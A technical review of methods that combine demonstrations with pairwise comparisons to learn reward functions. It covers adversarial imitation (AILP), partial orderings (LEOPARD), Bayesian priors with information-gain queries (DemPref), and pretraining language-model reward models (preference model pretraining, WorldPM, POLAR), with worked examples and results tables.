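Adversarial imitation learning, a popular family of methods for learning from demonstrations, also normally ends with a flat reward. These methods train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and reward the policy for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. The log odds from an ideal discriminator equal log(p(y) / π(y)), the same quantity that automatic labels produce. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, so all behaviour gets the same reward.

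*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023) explains that this makes comparisons hard to add because a comparison is evidence about a fixed reward, while the discriminator's score changes whenever the policy does. Its method, AILP, adds log π(y) back to the estimated log ratio, which leaves log p(y). In the example, this gives the maximum-entropy rewards of 0, −0.69 and −1.79 no matter which policy supplies the samples.

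AILP then applies the comparisons to this corrected reward, with a loss that is positive only when the reward ranks a pair wrongly. The usual Bradley-Terry loss was less stable, perhaps because it keeps pushing apart the scores of trajectories of nearly equal quality. Applying the comparisons without the log π correction also worked poorly, which supports the diagnosis. A weight on the comparison loss balances the two sources. The comparisons had almost no effect when the weight was 0.1, and the demonstrations had almost no effect when it was 100.

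Taranovic and colleagues tested AILP on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button, with simulated raters. With one demonstration and regular comparisons, it learned every task, and it learned faster than methods that used demonstrations only to initialise the policy or to generate the first comparisons. For the task of opening a window, they also varied the amount of each kind of feedback and the quality of the demonstrator:

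| Feedback | Expert demonstrator | Demonstrator who usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demonstration, no comparisons | 55% | 7% |
| No demonstrations, 1 comparison per 5,000 steps | 8% | 8% |
| 1 demonstration, 1 comparison per 5,000 steps | 77% | 75% |
| No demonstrations, 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps | 98% | 98% |
| 1 demonstration, 20 comparisons per 5,000 steps | 97% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates. When comparisons were scarce and the demonstrator was poor, using either source alone nearly always failed, but using both succeeded three times in four. With plenty of comparisons, adding the demonstration made no real difference. This is only one task, but it is unusually clear evidence that a bad demonstration can be valuable when comparisons are available to correct it.

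Even with the correction, AILP trains one network on two losses, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises the concern that these losses may conflict.

### LEOPARD's partial orderings

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid a separate demonstration loss by writing all feedback as partial orderings. A partial ordering ranks some pairs of trajectories and leaves others unranked. Their method, LEOPARD, treats each trajectory in an ordering as a choice over everything ranked below it:

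P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + the sum of exp(βR(τ′)) over every τ′ ranked below τ)

The likelihood of the ordering is the product of these probabilities, and a trajectory with nothing ranked below it contributes a factor of 1. The rationality coefficient β can differ between sources.

A comparison is an ordering of two trajectories, and in that case the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. The demonstrations form one large ordering that places every positive demonstration above every trajectory the agent has produced so far. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, the ordering includes those rankings too. LEOPARD can also learn from negative demonstrations (examples of what not to do) by placing them below the agent's trajectories.

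Suppose A and B are demonstrations, with A ranked higher, and C comes from the agent. If their rewards are 0, −0.69 and −1.79 respectively, the probability of choosing A over B and C is 0.6, and the probability of choosing B over C is 0.75. The likelihood of the full ordering, A then B then C, is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

This resembles the maximum-entropy likelihood, with the agent's trajectories in place of all possible behaviour. One practical difference is that the demonstration always appears in the denominator, so the loss can't fall below zero. LEOPARD can therefore train the reward model until the loss stops improving. The neural IRL method that Brown, Ek and Mullins used for comparison has a loss with no lower limit, so they had to choose a fixed number of training passes.

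They also prove that if the total loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the reward model ranks every pair in the data correctly. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example above, all three pairs are in the right order, yet the loss is −log 0.45 = 0.80. Real data will rarely meet the condition, since two raters who disagree about a single pair add at least 1.39 to the loss.

The theorem is more useful for showing the flaw in a simpler loss, which requires only that the demonstrations as a group score higher than the agent's trajectories. One demonstration with a very high score can satisfy this loss even if another scores below the agent's worst trajectory. The loss also raises the score of the highest-scoring demonstration the most, so whichever demonstration happens to score highest at the start tends to remain the highest.

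LEOPARD relies on the assumption behind automatic labels even more heavily than the Atari protocol did, because it adds the agent's latest trajectories to the ordering at every iteration. If the agent overtakes the demonstrator, the ordering misranks the agent's best trajectories. A similar problem arose at the bottom of the ordering in Cliff Walking, a grid world where the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The agent's early attempts were often as bad as the negative demonstrations, so Brown, Ek and Mullins stopped ranking one above the other in that task.

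### How well LEOPARD worked

The experiments covered Cliff Walking, a lunar landing game, and two simulated running robots, Half Cheetah and Ant. Each result is an average over 16 random seeds. Brown, Ek and Mullins compared LEOPARD with AILP and with a sequential combination, which fits a reward by IRL and then fine-tunes it on comparisons as in RLHF. For both AILP and the sequential combination, the table shows the best of several training settings.

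| Feedback | Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and comparisons | LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | IRL, then RLHF | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Demonstrations and comparisons | AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| Demonstrations | LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Demonstrations | IRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
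| Comparisons | LEOPARD | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | LEOPARD | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | LEOPARD | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Given both demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD beat the alternatives on all four tasks by a wide margin, but those alternatives were probably weaker than they needed to be. The sequential combination did worse on every task than IRL alone, which had twice as many demonstrations and no comparisons. Having fewer demonstrations may explain part of the gap. Training on comparisons may also have erased what the reward model had learned from the demonstrations, a risk that Brown, Ek and Mullins themselves point out.

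This test used only AILP's loss functions, without its exploratory pretraining or its method for choosing informative pairs. This version learned almost nothing on Half Cheetah. In Taranovic and colleagues' experiments, the full method matched the final performance of a strong comparison-only method on the same robot.

The Cliff Walking averages also leave out runs with extremely low scores. This removed 2 of 16 runs for LEOPARD and 7 of 16 for the sequential setting in the table, so it helped the sequential combination more.

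The other rows show whether mixing sources is better than collecting more of one. To make the budgets comparable, Brown, Ek and Mullins found how much of each source LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, then combined half of each amount. On Half Cheetah, the budgets were 8 demonstrations alone, 512 comparisons alone, or 4 demonstrations with 256 comparisons. One demonstration therefore counted as 64 comparisons there, compared with 32 in Cliff Walking and 128 in Ant.

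No mixture was best in every environment. Demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, and demonstrations combined with comparisons did best on Half Cheetah. In Cliff Walking, the highest score came from positive and negative demonstrations without comparisons, although the paper's text credits the mixture of all three. Negative demonstrations may have helped there because they show the agent falling off the cliff, a mistake it is likely to make. On Ant and Half Cheetah, replacing half the positive demonstrations with negative ones lowered the score considerably.

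Many of these differences could be due to noise. On Ant, demonstrations alone beat the combination by 370 points, but the two averages have standard errors of 390 and 322. The combination did better on Half Cheetah, but that gap is similarly uncertain. The best evidence that demonstrations alone can be better comes from Lunar Lander, where they scored −34 ± 26 and the combination scored −140 ± 50. The combination's clearest advantage is over comparisons alone in Cliff Walking, where agents trained only on comparisons never learned the task.

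The demonstrators in these experiments were agents trained on the true reward, and Brown, Ek and Mullins selected the best of them. This favours demonstrations, because comparisons have little to correct, and it makes LEOPARD's assumption that demonstrations are better than the agent's behaviour nearly true. Results may differ with human demonstrators. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) reports that design choices in adversarial imitation ranked differently when human demonstrations replaced artificial ones.

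## Using demonstrations as a prior that comparisons refine

A Bayesian method uses the demonstrations to assign a probability to every candidate reward, then revises those probabilities after each comparison. Unlike automatic labeling, it doesn't need to assume that the demonstration beats the policy's own attempt. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced such a method for robots, DemPref, in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues improved the way DemPref chooses comparisons and argued that demonstrations should come first.

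### From a demonstration to a belief

DemPref assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designer, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. The reward is R(τ) = θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the vector of features of trajectory τ and θ is the vector of their weights. The robot can compute the features but has to learn θ. To fix the scale of the reward, DemPref limits the Euclidean norm of θ to at most 1.

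The robot's belief is a probability distribution over θ, which starts out uniform. Each piece of feedback multiplies the belief by the likelihood of that feedback:

P(θ | feedback) ∝ P(θ) × [product over demonstrations of exp(β_D θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ)] × [product over comparisons of σ(β_C θ · (Φ(winner) − Φ(loser)))]

The sign ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. The bracketed terms are the maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry likelihoods, with a rationality coefficient for each source. The belief after the demonstrations is the prior for the comparisons.

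Suppose a robot arm can carry a cup past an obstacle by three routes. The direct route scores 3 for speed and 0 for clearance, the middle route scores 2 for each, and the detour scores 0 for speed and 3 for clearance. To keep the arithmetic short, we allow only three weight vectors and set both rationality coefficients to 1.

The demonstrator takes the direct route. The probability of that choice is 0.71 if only speed matters, 0.25 if both features matter and 0.04 if only clearance matters. The robot then shows a rater the direct route and the detour. The rater would prefer the detour with probability 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95 under the same three candidates. Multiplying and rescaling gives the new belief:

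| Weights (speed, clearance) | Start | After the demonstration | If the rater prefers the detour | If the rater prefers the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only (1, 0) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Both (0.7, 0.7) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Clearance only (0, 1) | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

If the rater prefers the detour, the average weight on clearance rises from 0.21 to 0.63. The demonstration still affects the result, since without it the same preference would have made "clearance only" the most likely candidate.

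Both DemPref papers leave out Z(θ) when computing the prior. This shortcut is safe only if Z(θ) is about the same for every candidate. In the example it changes little, giving "speed only" a probability of 0.69 instead of 0.71. But if the designer measured clearance from a different zero point, adding 2 to the clearance of every route, the shortcut would give "speed only" 0.33 and "both" 0.55, even though the demonstrator made the same choice from the same routes. The full formula would still give "speed only" 0.71. Subtracting each feature's average over the available trajectories removes most of this error when β_D is small.

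### Choosing the next comparison

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that shows random pairs wastes many questions. Palan and colleagues chose pairs by volume removal, which favors the pair whose answer is hardest to predict from the current belief. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal choice under this criterion. The answer is then random, so it is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing about the reward. Pairs of similar trajectories have a milder version of the same problem, and people find them hard to judge.

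Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain:

information gain = H(answer given the current belief) − average over θ of H(answer given θ)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the rater's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain given the rater's true weights. The best query is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the rater can give reliably.

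After the demonstration in the example, the two criteria disagree:

| Pair | Probability that the rater prefers the first route | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, direct | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Middle, direct | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Direct, detour | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Middle, detour | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Even with the identical pair ruled out, volume removal would compare the middle route with the direct one. Information gain favours comparing the direct route with the detour, because the candidates' predictions for that comparison differ so much.

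With many features, the robot can't list every possible θ. DemPref instead uses a random walk called Metropolis-Hastings to draw samples from the belief, then averages over them. For most of their tests, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random pairs in advance and scored all of them before each question.

Choosing questions by information gain recovered the true weights faster than choosing them by volume removal in all four of their simulated environments. They also tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a physical Fetch robot with a seven-jointed arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. On the driving and tossing tasks, people also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

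Information gain may not be the best way to choose comparisons, though. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measured how many simulated comparisons a reward model needed before it mispredicted only 10% of preferences. Random pairs took 958, information gain took 563, and a method called boundary lookahead took 413.

### Keeping the demonstration in the questions

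Palan and colleagues proposed using the demonstration a second time, in a procedure called iterated correction. Each query shows the demonstration alongside newly generated trajectories, and the person ranks them all. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next query. Every query therefore contains at least one sensible trajectory, even when the optimiser that generates the others gets stuck on poor ones.

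Iterated correction helped most when the demonstration was poor. In that case, plain DemPref needed about 20 queries on a lunar landing task, and far more than 25 on the driving task, to match what iterated correction achieved in 10. With a good demonstration, plain DemPref needed about 15 queries on lunar landing and 20 on driving. However, ranking three trajectories can provide up to 2.6 bits of information, so the person may also be doing more work per query.

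### How many comparisons a demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues tested how much the prior helped in simulations of driving, lunar landing and reaching with the Fetch arm. An optimiser given the true weights produced the demonstrations, and a simulated rater answered queries chosen by volume removal. They measured accuracy as the average cosine similarity between the true weights and samples from the belief, which is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights.

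With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref reached an accuracy that, without the demonstration, took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in lunar landing and 20 in reaching. The demonstration therefore saved 10 to 25 comparisons. The setup describes runs of 25 comparisons, so the 30 and 35 figures must come from longer runs or from extrapolation. Each condition had only eight runs.

Adding more demonstrations helped less reliably. Three were better than one in lunar landing, but in driving they helped only during the first 10 comparisons. In reaching, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the reaching demonstrations, which concentrated the belief about the reward in the wrong region.

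In the cup example, the probability of "speed only" is 0.96 after three demonstrations of the direct route. If the rater then prefers the detour, it falls only to 0.68, whereas the same preference after a single demonstration would lower it to 0.17. The formula treats the three demonstrations as independent evidence, but they may all share one cause, such as a joystick that makes detours difficult.

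### Teaching a physical robot

Fifteen people, six of them with experience in robotics, taught the physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its arm low. Each person used both Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because the two systems had performed about equally well with them when the teacher was simulated. They tested the learned rewards with the objects in new positions.

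Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better than the IRL robot, and they would rather use it again (p = 0.02 for each). Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The IRL robot often made no attempt to reach the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query.

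This study shows that comparisons can make up for poor human demonstrations, but not that the demonstrations were useful, because it didn't include a robot trained on comparisons alone. The evidence that demonstrations are useful comes from the simulations, where they were much better than most people could give with a keyboard.

### Should demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information about θ as the reverse order. The proof splits the total information into two parts:

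I(θ; demonstrations and answers) = I(θ; demonstrations) + I(θ; answers | demonstrations)

Here I is the expected reduction in uncertainty about θ. The demonstrations contribute the same amount whenever they arrive, because the person would give the same ones either way. But if the robot collects them first, it can choose comparisons about what is still uncertain, rather than risk asking about something the demonstrations would have settled.

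The argument is sound for a single comparison, or for a robot that plans its whole series of questions optimally. DemPref picks the best next question each time, without looking further ahead. A series chosen this way can be worse than one chosen with less knowledge, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such step-by-step choices have no guarantee under information gain. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect the result but doesn't prove it for DemPref.

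In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better than adding it later. They ran four tasks 100 times each, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and used the best trajectory in the dataset as the demonstration. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy far more than adding it late, especially during the first few comparisons. They used only one demonstration because, with more, the order made very little difference.

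The theorem's assumptions can also fail in practice:

- The demonstrator may be biased in a way that the likelihood ignores. Information gain measures how certain the robot expects to become, and a robot can become certain of the wrong weights.
- Later demonstrations may be better than early ones. Someone who has compared several trajectories may have a clearer idea of what they want, or the robot may be able to request a demonstration of exactly what the comparisons left unclear.
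- Demonstrations may be too expensive. The theorem compares two orders for the same feedback, so it gives no reason to collect a demonstration when a few cheap comparisons would do.

DemPref subtracts each query's cost from its information gain and stops when no query's gain exceeds its cost. The designer has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

### Correcting a misleading prior

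Merker and colleagues discard the evidence about neglected features by editing this kind of belief before the robot asks any questions. They approximate the belief by a Gaussian distribution, flatten it for the neglected features, and concentrate it near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task. For the remaining features, they keep the learned weights and their uncertainty. When the robot then chooses pairs by information gain, it selects ones that differ in the neglected features without further instruction.

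The Gaussian approximation on its own did worse than the unedited belief, so the editing must account for the improvement. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights helped less than the full method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence. However, if the method wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good evidence, and the robot does worse at first, until comparisons replace that evidence.

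The robot can also tell the rater which feature it is unsure about. Twelve people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee, with and without the edited prior and these explanations. After 10 comparisons, the edited prior and the explanations had each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the queries easier to answer. Merker and colleagues supplied the correct diagnosis in this study, so the results only show how well the method works when the diagnosis is right.

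In simulations, explanations helped early on but often hurt as comparisons accumulated. A rater who considers only the distance from a person doesn't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

### When the features are missing

An edited prior can't help with a feature the designer never included. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) extends DemPref from weighted sums to any reward formula with adjustable parameters, but the formula still takes known features as input. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces those features with a neural network that scores the robot's state directly.

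Their method turns all feedback into comparisons. It makes many slightly distorted copies of each demonstration and trains the network to score the original above them. These labels are also automatic, but the lower-ranked trajectories come from distorting the demonstration instead of from the policy, so the labels don't become wrong when the policy improves. They assume that small changes to a demonstration make it worse, which is false if the person consistently stops short of the goal.

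The method treats corrections similarly. When a person pushes the moving arm onto a better path, the corrected segment must score above both the original segment and distorted copies of itself. Ordinary comparisons use the Bradley-Terry loss, and the total loss is the sum over all three kinds of feedback. Three separately trained networks approximate samples from a belief about the reward, and the robot asks the person to compare pairs on which the networks disagree. It then finds the highest-scoring trajectory by direct optimisation, which avoids trial-and-error learning next to a person.

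Mehta and Losey compared this neural method with DemPref using 500 simulated people, who each cared about three features and gave one demonstration and 10 comparisons. When DemPref was given all three features, it learned better behaviour than the neural method. When one was missing, it did worse than the neural method, and its behaviour deteriorated as it received more comparisons. It could fit the answers only by adjusting the weights of the other two features, so correct answers pushed those weights in the wrong direction. If more comparisons make a robot's behaviour worse, a missing feature is therefore one likely cause.

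In another simulation, the robot received six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections seemed especially useful, since corrections alone did better than demonstrations and comparisons together. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot updating its behaviour after each correction, so the next one could address a remaining mistake.

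Fifteen people then each taught a physical robot arm one of three tasks, five people per task, again with six pieces of feedback. The unified method had significantly lower error than adversarial IRL and an adaptation of the Atari protocol on all three tasks. It significantly beat simple imitation only on the task of keeping away from the user. The Atari protocol was at a clear disadvantage because it was designed for thousands of comparisons and received four. Participants significantly preferred the unified method to adversarial IRL and the Atari protocol, but their preference for it over imitation was not significant. Training time may have influenced them, since the unified method and imitation took about 10 minutes and the other two took over 15.

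### Recent work on larger rewards

Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network makes the Bayesian calculation much harder. A Gaussian belief over n parameters requires a table of n² entries recording how they vary together, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, shrink this table by letting the parameters vary only along a few directions. They find these directions by training briefly on an initial set of comparisons and recording how the parameters move. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then updates the belief after each answer.

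On simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and ran much faster. It makes information gain practical for neural reward models, but Zhou and Biyik used no demonstrations. Their belief starts centred on the network from the initial training, and one could naturally train that network on demonstrations instead. It is an open question whether demonstrations would save as many comparisons here as they did for DemPref.

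Other recent work changes the comparisons the robot asks for or the prior it starts from. *CRED* (2026) chooses the trajectories people compare and also designs the environments in which they compare them. It was tested with six comparisons per task. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the reward to make learning from comparisons more efficient. In its study, five volunteers could see each clip's true score, but in some pairs most of them preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy. A simulated rater that follows the true score would rarely give that answer, so the efficiency gains measured in simulation may not carry over to people.

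## Starting a language-model reward model from a useful checkpoint

A Bayesian update over the billions of weights in a language model is impractical, so developers train a network on the first source, save a checkpoint (a copy of its weights), and continue training from that checkpoint on the comparisons. The weights carry information from the first source into the second stage. The common design for reward models already does a simple version of this, since training starts from a language model instead of random weights.

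### What a checkpoint contributes

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Take a language model and remove the output layer that turns its final internal state into token probabilities.
2. Attach a scalar head, the small linear layer that outputs the reward. Its weights usually start at random.
3. Optionally, train the whole network on a first source of rankings, such as votes on forum answers or demonstration contrasts.
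4. Train it on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The checkpoint contributes internal representations of text, but it contributes scores for ranking responses only if step 3 is included. In the example with responses A, B and C, the SFT policy writes A six times as often as C. Without step 3, a reward model built from that policy initially has no tendency to score A above C, because step 1 removed the layer that produced the policy's probabilities.

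Suppose step 3 fits the ten demonstrations, so training on the comparisons starts from rewards of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. If each response has its own free score, every update on a comparison of A with B raises one of their scores, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves C's score unchanged.

| Stage | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the demonstrations | 0 | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| After the comparisons | −1.04 | 0.35 | −1.79 |
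| The same rewards, shifted so that R(A) = 0 | 0 | 1.39 | −0.75 |

The comparisons have replaced the first ranking of A and B, and B ends up 1.39 above A, as it would from any other starting point. But C keeps its low score. With the SFT model as the reference policy and λ = 1, the final policy writes C 2.6% of the time, instead of 53% when its score was an arbitrary 3.

A checkpoint is therefore weaker than a Bayesian prior. DemPref keeps the likelihood of the demonstrations in its formula no matter how many comparisons are added, whereas the loss in step 4 has no demonstration term. The starting point matters only where the comparisons leave the reward undetermined or where training stops early. Stopping halfway in the example would leave B only 0.35 above A, so the learning rate and the number of passes act as an unintended source weight.

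A neural network uses the same weights to score every response. Step 4 can therefore change the scores of responses that appear in no comparison, and the network may lose something useful it learned in step 3, which researchers call forgetting.

### The early choice of an SFT model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) starts its reward model from a language model already fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, adds a randomly initialised head, and trains on comparisons of summaries. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), also describes starting from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. It uses 6-billion-parameter reward models even for much larger policies, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

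Both teams then used demonstrations again to fix the additive constant that comparisons can't determine, shifting all rewards so that the demonstrations scored 0 on average. Zeng and colleagues point out in their tutorial that fixing the reward of one reference response makes the best-fitting reward unique. A single shift for the whole dataset can't set every demonstration's reward to 0, so a response that scores above 0 isn't necessarily better than the demonstration for its own prompt.

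Stiennon and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with data, which gives a rough way to estimate how many comparisons a good checkpoint could replace. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. On that task, a checkpoint that raised accuracy by 2.2% would help about as much as collecting four times as many comparisons. That would save a lot of work, since labelling their training set took thousands of hours.

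### Preference model pretraining

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested step 3 directly. They collected public texts that people had in effect already ranked:

- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ordered mainly by votes
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, also ordered by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism

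They called training on these pairs preference model pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on one of seven smaller tasks: choosing the better summary, picking the most sensible continuation of a description, and five kinds of ethical judgment. They fine-tuned the control models in the same way, but without first pretraining them on ranked texts.

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage significantly improved accuracy in models above about a billion parameters but didn't appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, but less. One would expect this of a warm start, since the starting point matters less when there are more comparisons to train on.

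The stage worked only with an additional loss that trained the network to reproduce the better text in each pair. Training on the rankings alone helped when fine-tuning data were very scarce, but with more data it did worse than skipping the stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that the network was learning trivial features, such as length and word frequency, and that the imitation loss pushed it towards more substantial ones. Imitation alone did about as well as skipping the stage. This casts some doubt on whether an SFT start helps much by itself, although imitating popular forum posts isn't the same as SFT on expert demonstrations for the task.

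Askell and colleagues also improved results by weakening the ranking used in pretraining. They replaced each pair, in which text A beats text B, with two new pairs. In one, A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad", and in the other, B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". The network learns to recognise good and bad texts without placing them all on a single scale. Compared with pretraining on the original rankings, this raised accuracy by 5% after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and by 2% after fine-tuning on 5,000.

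Their explanation is that a ranking of forum posts can be wrong for the final task, and fine-tuning must then correct it. To test this, they ranked a set of symbols arbitrarily and pretrained models on versions of that ranking scrambled to different degrees. The more the first ranking differed from the final one, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Some forgetting is therefore desirable. In the running example, if the raters are right, the comparisons should overwrite the experts' ranking of A above B.

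### Starting from demonstration contrasts

Askell and colleagues also compared ranked public data with demonstration contrasts. They kept the better Reddit text in each pair but replaced the worse one with a sample from a 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the better texts. They used the same number of pairs and the same subsequent fine-tuning for both versions.

The contrasts transferred significantly better to picking sensible continuations and somewhat better to judging summaries, but results on the ethics tasks were mixed. Askell and colleagues offer the simple explanation that all the wrong continuations and many of the summaries came from models, while the ethics tasks contained no model-written text. Demonstration contrasts can teach surface differences between human and model text, which would help when the wrong answers are always model-written.

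RLHF comparisons normally pair two samples from a policy, so recognising human authorship wouldn't help rank them. The advantage was smaller on the summaries, which are more relevant to RLHF because raters had compared them for quality. The demonstrations were also only the more popular of two Reddit texts. Using carefully written expert answers in the contrasts could work better, or it could make the human text even easier to recognise by its style.

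### WorldPM

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated preference model pretraining on a larger scale. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Stack Exchange gave the best results on all five benchmarks, and its mathematics board alone did almost as well as the whole site. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs.

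The effect of more data depended on the test. Models of every size steadily got better at rejecting answers that were off-topic, incomplete or contained planted errors. On questions with a checkable answer, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, and the smallest didn't generalise to any of these tests. Agreement with subjective judgments of quality levelled off early or got worse at all three sizes.

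A short first stage mostly teaches the model to prefer longer answers, so a checkpoint saved after it may carry that preference. Early in training, the models correctly ranked 82% of pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose slowly with the amount of data.

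Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three sets of comparisons, with and without the forum stage, to test the checkpoint as a starting point. Each cell in the table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy without the forum stage, then with it, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 (RLHFlow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
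| Correct mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Off-topic or erroneous answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Planted factual errors | 81.0 → 82.2 | 80.2 → 79.5 | 85.7 → 84.5 |

The gains were largest with 7,000 comparisons and mostly small with 800,000. With the forum stage, a model trained on 7,000 comparisons beat one trained on 100,000 without it on all five tests. The three datasets also differ in quality, so the forum stage may not account for all of this fourteenfold reduction in comparisons. Trained annotators had carefully labelled HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons, and even without the forum stage, the model trained on them scored within 0.4 points of the one trained on UltraFeedback's 100,000 at predicting chatbot users' choices. A cleaner estimate of the reduction would need subsets of a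 single dataset.

The last two rows show forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the WorldPM models scored around 90% on both tests. After fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, the score on planted errors was 82.2%, barely better than that of the model that had skipped the forum stage. The score on off-topic and erroneous answers held up after 7,000 comparisons, but after 800,000 it was no better than without the forum stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupts simple features most easily.

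Their procedure couldn't have prevented this, because they kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons from the fine-tuning dataset. That loss doesn't measure whether the model can still do what it learned in the forum stage. A developer who wants to preserve a particular ability needs to test for it during step 4, or keep training on the first source, as in joint training.

The forum stage also improved policies. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house comparisons, one starting from WorldPM, and used each for reinforcement learning. On their in-house tests, the WorldPM start raised scores from 56.6 to 64.5 for code and from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing, and by 1 to 5 points on the other three tests.

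Most of the accuracy gains in the table are on mathematics and code, where developers can often check answers automatically and may not need a reward model. The forum stage added at most 2 points on chatbot users' choices. Wang and colleagues conclude that improving rewards for subjective qualities will depend more on better ways of collecting and modelling judgments than on additional pretraining data.

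### POLAR

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, designed a first stage that needs no judgments of quality. Their method, POLAR, trains a network to recognise whether two texts come from the same language model. One model continues a passage twice, giving y₁ and y₂, and another model continues it once, giving y₃. The network sees a prompt, a reference and a candidate, and its loss is

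−log σ(R(x, y₁, y₂) − R(x, y₁, y₃))

When y₁ is the reference, a continuation from the model that wrote y₁ should score higher than one from a different model. The texts came from 184 models and checkpoints, and the data for the larger network contained 3.6 trillion tokens.

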